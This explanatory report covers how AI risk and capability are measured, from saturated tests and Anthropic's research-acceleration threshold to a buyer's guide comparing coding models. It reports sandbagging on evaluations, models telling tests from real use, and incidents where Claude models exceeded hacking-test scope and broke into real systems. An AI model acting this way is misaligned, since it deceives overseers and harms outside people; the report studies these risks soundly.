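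Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. Models with the ability fail the easy test only 2% of the time, and models without it fail 90% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to about 0.6%. If it passes, the chance rises to 71%, which is a good reason to run harder tests.

A year or two later, even harmless models have enough knowledge to pass. 99% of models with the ability pass, as do 97% of those without it, so a pass leaves the chance that the new model has the ability at 20%, where it started. The developer has lost its evidence that the model is safe, although the saturated test hasn't shown that it is dangerous.

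Most of Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research autonomously had saturated by its February 2026 risk report, so the company relied instead on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) criticised the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 had answered "no" and were a random sample of the staff, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on later evidence, including its own evaluations.

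The problem had grown by August, when Anthropic wrote of its unreleased Model 2 that the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities.

Ruling out a capability based on a test also assumes that the model tried. A model that recognises a test could fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility of stronger hidden abilities among the limitations of its argument.

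### What each kind of number can contribute

| Measurement | Most useful for | Main weakness in a safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark percentage | ruling out an ability while models still fail easy items | saturation |
| Time horizon | judging whether a model could carry out a long project alone | mostly covers software tasks that a program can mark |
| Uplift trial | measuring how much a model helps people | slow, imprecise and soon out of date |
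| Incidence figure | showing that a failure happens, and checking safeguards | arrives only after the model is in use |

A model's time horizon can be used to rule out success on long projects only while the horizon is short. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives a model with a two-hour horizon about a 2% chance of completing a task that takes a person 160 hours, or roughly a month of work. If the horizon grows to 40 hours, the chance rises to 23%, which is far too high to rule out success. Both figures assume that the formula still holds at 160 hours, and they are for a single attempt, whereas a patient attacker can try more than once.

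Thresholds like the one for biological weapons concern how much help people get from a model, and an uplift trial comes closest to measuring that. The biology trial described earlier made a tenfold gain on typical tasks look very unlikely, but it tested only models from the summer of 2025. A company that releases a new model every few months would usually have to make its safety decisions before such a trial was over.

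A single incident can show that a model is capable of dangerous behaviour, even if the rate of that behaviour is uncertain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (95% interval about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the testers had asked the model to hack, given it internet access and switched off its usual safeguards.

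Showing that there are no other incidents is much harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was among some transcripts with internet access that this search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

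Four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or less than one per 100 million, don't give a useful failure rate. Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, so the total includes huge numbers of transcripts in which the model had no chance to break into anything. A first filter selected 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude itself reviewed them, so the count would also omit any incident that either one missed.

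### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because the other dangers could then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI could cause a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect capability progress at twice the normal rate. Automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The normal rate is either the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers found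 the earlier wording unclear.

"Twice as fast" means that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the old pace. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, so "effective compute" grows ninefold. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines effective compute as the factor by which developers using the older algorithms would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model.

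Anthropic's definition measures progress by the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one. Effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year, so the threshold would be a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase in one year. An 18-fold increase would double the yearly growth factor but equal about 1.3 normal years of progress, since ln(18)/ln(9) ≈ 1.3.

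On a capability index, as with Epoch's estimate of acceleration, the ratio of two rates of progress depends on how the points on the scale are spaced. Saying that progress is "twice as fast" therefore requires an interval scale, where equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability, but a ranking is enough to say that a model is "better than any earlier model".

Anthropic's "two years at baseline" also depends on the choice of scale. A lag in months between two developers doesn't depend on the scale if both reach the same level. But nobody has observed Anthropic reaching its current level at the old pace, so estimating how long that would have taken requires extending the old trend, and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

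### METR's assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team didn't test the unreleased models.

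Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The public evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
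| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fit the data about equally well. So the data don't determine how far apart the points on the scale should be, and therefore can't show whether the pace has doubled.

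The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. A recent pace of 29 index points a year is 1.9 times an earlier pace of about 15, but only 1.45 times as fast if Anthropic's normal pace were 20. METR notes that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers are that Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were and that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

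METR also tried to find the cause of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

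In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. People answered with emoji, and the skilled programmers in METR's first trial had thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person is also a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

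Anthropic redacted material that may include some of the strongest evidence. METR says the company did this to keep information from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on these. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

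Headlines can easily leave out the qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

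In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and concludes that the company appears to have already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the assessment team and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. She also argues that doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in the work researchers do.

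In the policy's example, effective compute has to grow 81-fold in a year. If computing power still grows threefold, better algorithms must supply the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would need to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

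rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With compute unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about ten times, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

This is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, but both numbers are very uncertain, so the match isn't strong support. Tripling the rate would take about five times the labour if labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, and about 39 times if it were 0.3.

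Critics have mostly questioned the shape of the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more computing power than the trend predicts, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. It adds that Anthropic may optimise more for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

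METR had seen the redacted evidence, which these critics hadn't, and its published chart includes scores for both public and unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a single jump could explain the public models' scores alone, but not once the unreleased models are included. dprkay, using the same chart, agrees that a jump alone doesn't explain the data.

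In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. He has changed his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold it back later. He argues that the result also matters for people who doubt that AI caused the recent speed-up, because if they are right, ordinary research effort produces more progress than they thought.

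Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends heavily on where the burden of proof lies. If METR's central judgement is about two, the chance that the true figure is above two is roughly even, which neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out. The policy's condition about the cause is easier to meet because it requires only that a substantial role for AI be plausible, and METR's guess of 80% clearly satisfies that.

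A company that uses the threshold as a warning should act once there is an even chance that the threshold has been crossed, since waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of a warning. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond by keeping comprehensive logs of AI development, testing its models' alignment systematically, and publishing risk reports that outside experts review, but not necessarily by stopping development. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including defences against the best-resourced attackers, but hasn't promised to adopt them alone.

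### Low risk without adequate evidence

Anthropic's August report also covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, unknown misalignment is very unlikely.

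In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

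These judgements are compatible, because the models' limited capabilities can justify confidence even if the rest of the argument is inadequate. But this reason for confidence is temporary. As models improve, Anthropic will have to rely more on evidence about their behaviour and on safeguards, which are the parts that METR found weak. It will also need tests that can show when the models' capabilities are no longer limited, which its own most concrete tests can no longer do.

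The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what models can do. They must use state-of-the-art evaluations, which can include question sets, adversarial tests and uplift studies. They must also try to draw out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, leave a margin for error, and keep monitoring after release. In most cases, they also need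 independent evaluators.

The Code also calls for external validity, meaning that results should be a good guide to what happens outside the test. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains why this is difficult. It describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

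Because of this gap, a safety margin matters more than a precise score. If a company would need much stronger security once a model reaches a certain level of ability, it should start preparing when its tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached a somewhat lower level. The size of the margin should depend on how wrong the tests have been before and how long the safeguards take to build.

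### Fixed numbers or argued judgement?

The main argument for numerical thresholds is that they make it harder for a company to change its mind when a model turns out to be valuable. Outsiders can also check them. Because Anthropic had named a factor of two as its threshold, METR could compare the public statement that it had not yet been reached with private estimates that came very close to it.

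Anthropic used to lean further in this direction. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the relevant threshold or had the required safeguards. Semafor describes the old policy as a binary trigger that would stop training past a certain point unless the company could be certain of safety. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses, partly because executives saw little sense in binding one company while its competitors pressed ahead. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, so the old commitments were never as binding as many people thought.

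There are also good technical reasons to rely on judgement. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and the rapid saturation of its research tests supports this. A fixed score can also become a target for training, or give people false confidence in a poor scale. If the rule were "AECI growth above 2", Anthropic could have passed or failed depending on which analysis it chose, even among those that fit the data about equally well.

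But an argument's usefulness depends on the scrutiny it gets. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties judge whether the arguments are adequate. That is difficult when the company controls what the public can see. METR's staff could at least read the evidence redacted from the public version, but most other experts who might find a mistake could not.

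A company can use a measurement to trigger a review without using it to make the final decision. For example, it could choose five reasonable measures of acceleration in advance and invite outside reviewers as soon as any of them exceeds 1.5. The reviewers would then weigh all the evidence, and the company would have to explain publicly if it rejected their advice. Under this rule, METR's main AECI estimate of 1.9 would have triggered a review without anyone having to decide whether the true value was 2. Anthropic's policy already says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

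## Choosing and using an AI system in an organisation

Most organisations choose among models that are already on sale and never have to judge whether a model is safe to release. They can usually undo a bad choice, so they can learn a lot from cheap tests. For example, a firm that maintains business software could use the steps below to choose an AI system to fix the bugs its customers report. The costs are rough guesses for a comparison of two models on 110 tasks.

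| Step | Evidence it yields | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the outcome and the costly errors | a definition of success, and a price for each kind of failure | two meetings |
| 2. Make a shortlist from public scores | which models are worth testing | a day |
| 3. Sample the firm's own tasks | a test that resembles the real workload | a week |
| 4. Test the product as staff will use it | success rates, running costs and delays | one or two weeks of an engineer's time |
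| 5. Have staff judge the results blind | the share of work they would accept, and the time needed to repair the rest | 60 hours of reviewing |
| 6. Pilot with random assignment | the effect on the outcome named in step 1 | two or three months |
| 7. Monitor, and retest after changes | failures that everyone missed, and new ones | 15 hours a month, plus each retest |

A firm that fixes ten bugs a month should probably stop after step 5, because a pilot would cost more than choosing the wrong model.

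Official guidance only partly covers how to choose and use an AI system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, written partly for organisations that deploy AI. The draft covers defining the objective, selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. The guidance that NAAIMES published in July doesn't cover how to build your own tests or interpret the results.

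### Naming the outcome and the costly errors

The outcome should be something the firm already cares about and can count, such as fixed bugs that customers don't report again within 30 days. Lines of code would be easier to count, but the total could rise without benefiting customers.

The firm should also estimate how much each kind of failure would cost. A fix that obviously doesn't work might waste 20 minutes of a programmer's time, while one that corrupts invoices without anyone noticing could lose the firm a customer. It's best to agree on these estimates before anyone sees the results, because people who already have a favourite model will be tempted to choose figures that favour it.

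### From public scores to a shortlist

On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and agent work, with a large table of scores. On AI SWE, a private test drawn from Amazon's own work, Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Ergo led by 74.2% to 71.3% on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, but trailed by 31.5 to 62.3 on another, FrontierSWE v2. A buyer who looked at only one of these results could conclude that Ergo is slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 or much worse.

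The same table includes GDPval-AA 1.0, a test of professional work on which all 13 models score between 78.7 and 90.8. One of those models passed only 4% of the AI SWE tasks, so GDPval-AA would be a poor guide for choosing a coding model.

The firm should look at several benchmarks close to its own work and drop only the models that do badly on most of them. Keeping a poor model on the list adds some hours of testing, but a good model dropped at this stage won't be considered again. Practical requirements may shorten the list more than scores do. For example, a firm that can't let its customers' code leave its own computers could run Ergo there, but not Opus.

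### Sampling the organisation's own work

The firm should draw its test tasks at random from recent bug reports, including the tedious and badly described ones. If it asks staff to pick good test cases, they will tend to pick clear, interesting problems.

A random sample will contain few of the rare tasks where mistakes are most expensive. If 5% of bugs involve payments, 110 random tasks will include only five or six of them. The firm could add 40 more payment bugs and weight the results by how common each kind of bug is in its real workload. Suppose a model fixes 88% of ordinary bugs and 60% of payment bugs. Its plain average on the enlarged test is 80%, but its expected success rate on the real workload is 0.95 × 88% + 0.05 × 60%, or 87%.

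The sample should include every language that customers use. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on voters' questions in June and found that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash in English (89% to 84%), but its score was 7 points lower in Spanish, while Gemini's was more than 20 points lower.

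The tasks should also stay private, so that they don't end up in a future model's training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that similarly tests models on data they haven't seen.

How many tasks does it take to tell a model that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time? If each model gets its own random set of tasks, the usual formula is

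n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.9, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 tasks for each model.

Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the number needed to tell them apart. If 12% of the tasks are solved only by the better model and 2% only by the weaker one, about 110 shared tasks are enough. Twenty are far too few, since the weaker model would tie or win about one time in six. Smaller differences take many more tasks to detect. Distinguishing an 85% success rate from a 90% one takes nearly 700 tasks per model when each model gets a separate set.

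NIST has also published statistical guidance, AI 800-3, partly for buyers. It distinguishes accuracy on the tasks in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar tasks, and ExecutiveGov notes that the two may differ and need different calculations. A buyer nearly always needs the second, because it will use the system on new tasks, such as fixing bugs that were not in its test.

A single task can't give a success rate, but it can reveal differences that are missing from public scores. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien had Ergo and Opus 5.5 each turn the same podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Opus produced 32 verified links and Ergo produced 20. Opus also asked whether to leave out a personal topic about the guest, which Ergo included without asking. But Ergo opened the pages it linked to, which Opus didn't do, and noticed that one startup's team was joining another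 company. Bien ran each model only once, so some of these differences might disappear in a second run.

### Testing the product people will use

A dispute before the US midterm elections shows why it matters which version of a product is tested. The Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots voters' real questions about how to vote. NPR reported the results on 2 November, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them.

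In October, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The first figure is an average across systems that differed widely. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

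Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude, so some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the web and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. De la Fuente and colleagues, who used APIs for five of their six models, warn that an API may lack the consumer product's instructions, filters and election safeguards. But the nonprofit's case is somewhat stronger, because it had made a direct comparison, while Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been missing. The comparison was internal, so outsiders would need to see the paired answers to settle the matter.

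The products were also changing that month. On 15 October, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported the company's plan. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), a similar feature was live in ChatGPT by 20 October. So even on the web, the same question could have gone to a different product at the end of October than at the start.

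Which version to test depends on who will use the results. A voter needs to know how the consumer chatbot behaves, but a city council that builds its own voter helpline on Claude's API needs to test that helpline. Claude's score on the web would be a poor guide to the helpline's performance if the helpline lacked the official voting data. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* made a similar point in 2024, saying that many voters would probably use these models through apps built on APIs, often without knowing it.

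The model named in a benchmark result may not be the one that produced the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some of the testers' prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A firm whose ordinary work triggers the same fallback could pay for Fable 5 but receive answers from Opus 4.8.

Our software firm should therefore test with the instructions, documents, tools, filters and spending limits that its staff will have, and record which model produced each answer. It should also send follow-up messages, because they can change the response. When NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, all five declined at first. After NPR said the user was in a hurry and asked again, four listed candidates to consider.

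The firm can use records of real requests to decide where to concentrate its testing. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were specifically about elections or voting, but only 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. A test limited to those requests would miss about 98% of the election conversations.

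### What staff would accept

Next, the programmers who normally review fixes should judge the models' work without knowing where it came from. Someone should first remove obvious giveaways, such as the cheerful summary a model often adds at the end. The firm can also mix in about 30 fixes by its own staff, as METR did with human-written fixes in its study of software maintainers. If reviewers accept only 80% of their colleagues' work, the firm shouldn't expect them to accept 95% of a model's.

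Besides accepting or rejecting each fix, reviewers should record how many minutes it took to find and correct the problem, because that time largely determines which model is cheaper. Having a second person judge a fifth of the fixes will show how much the acceptance rate depends on the reviewer. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 220 AI fixes and 30 human ones takes about 60 hours, and the second reviews add about 12.

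### When the cheaper model wins

The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) relays Amazon's figure that Ergo completed tasks in the AI SWE test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, and advises buyers to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. Suppose one run costs $0.10 with Ergo and $1 with Opus, their success rates are 65% and 85%, and each failure costs c dollars to find and repair. The expected cost of a task is then

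Ergo: 0.10 + 0.35c

Opus: 1 + 0.15c

Ergo saves $0.90 on each run but fails on an extra 20% of tasks, so the two are equal when 0.20c = 0.90, or c = $4.50:

| Cost of a failure | Ergo, per task | Opus, per task |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.45 | $1.15 |
| $4.50 | $1.68 | $1.68 |
| $20 | $7.10 | $4.00 |

If a programmer's time costs $60 an hour, $4.50 pays for four and a half minutes. Ergo is the better choice only if people can find and repair its failures in less time than that.

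The result depends on actual prices as well as their ratio. Amazon reports an average of $1.41 per task for Ergo on AI SWE, which implies about $14 for Opus. At those prices, the break-even point rises to about $63, or just over an hour of the programmer's time. Bien's podcast job cost $0.21 to $0.35 with Ergo and $1.04 with Opus, which is only three to five times as much. A buyer should measure both running costs and success rates in its own test.

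The values of c used so far apply only if someone notices every failure. Suppose a failure costs $2 when a reviewer catches it and $50 when it reaches a customer. If reviewers catch every failure, Ergo is cheaper, at $0.80 per task against $1.30 for Opus. If reviewers miss one in ten, the average failure costs 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $50, or $6.80. Ergo then costs $2.48 per task and Opus $2.02. Opus becomes cheaper once reviewers miss more than about 5% of failures.

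Ergo can become the cheaper choice again if reviewers miss a larger share of Opus's failures. They may get careless with a model that is usually right, or its rarer mistakes may be harder to spot. If they miss 10% of Ergo's failures and 30% of Opus's, then 3.5 bad fixes in every 100 tasks reach customers with Ergo and 4.5 with Opus. Opus would then cost $3.46 per task and Ergo $2.48, even though Opus succeeds more often.

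A third option is to run Ergo first and give its failures to Opus. If automated tests catch every failure for free, the runs cost $0.10 + 0.35 × $1 = $0.45, and people must repair at most 15% of tasks. The total is at most 0.45 + 0.15c, which is always less than the cost of using Opus alone, and less than the cost of using Ergo alone when c is above $1.75. The weakness is again detection, because failures that the tests miss never reach Opus.

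### Piloting the whole workflow

The calculation treats each bug separately, but in a company several people handle each bug in turn. Angela Aristidou, a management scholar at University College London, argues for evaluating AI within the teams and workflows that use it, not only on isolated tasks.

Suppose the firm's programmers write 60 fixes a week and its reviewers can check 70. With AI, the programmers write 100. A test of individual programmers would show a gain of 67%, but the firm can release only 70 fixes a week, a gain of 17%, and the backlog waiting for review grows by 30 every week. If reviewers speed up to clear it, they may miss more failures, and missed failures reversed the cost comparison.

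To detect this, the firm can run a randomised trial like those described earlier, but assign whole teams to AI or to their current tools. Otherwise, colleagues in different groups could review one another's code, which would make the difference between the groups harder to measure. A firm with only six teams will get an imprecise answer, so it might have each team alternate between AI and its current tools every few weeks.

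Critics object that a firm's own evaluations of AI systems are slow and hard to compare. The supplier may have replaced the model by the time a three-month pilot ends. The result also depends on the firm's reviewers and habits, so it can't be ranked against another firm's.

This is a serious problem for anyone ranking models for the public, but it matters less to a buyer, who only has to compare its own options. What a pilot reveals about the workflow can also remain useful after the model is replaced. If reviewing is the bottleneck, it will probably still be one with a better model, although the success rate will need measuring again. The sensible compromise is to compare models on sampled tasks, which is quick, and pilot only the best one.

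### After adoption

Once the system is in use, the most valuable thing to measure is the share of failures that reviewers miss. The firm can estimate this by choosing 30 accepted fixes at random each month and having someone examine each for half an hour. If the auditors find no bad fixes in 300 audits, the rate of bad fixes is probably below 1%, provided that they would have noticed any.

Other records are harder to interpret. Shorter review times, for example, could mean that the fixes are better or that people have stopped reading them. To find out which, a manager can occasionally add a deliberately faulty fix to the review queue and remove it before release if nobody objects.

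Suppliers can change a product without much warning. While the nonprofit States United was studying answers to election questions, Google's AI began, around 2 February 2026, to return lists of links instead of written summaries. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that the change was uneven across topics and seemed more pronounced for election questions. Software that expected a written answer could have failed after this change, even if the underlying model was the same.

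Running 20 tasks every night would catch a change like that, but not a fall in success from 90% to 80%. To catch that, the firm should rerun the full test whenever the model, instructions, tools or connected data change. At the prices above, 110 runs would cost between $11 and about $1,550, and blind review of the results would take another 28 hours. With an open-weight model, the firm can keep the old version running until the new one passes. It should also replace some of the tasks every few months, because customers will report new kinds of bugs and staff will gradually tune their instructions to the existing tasks.
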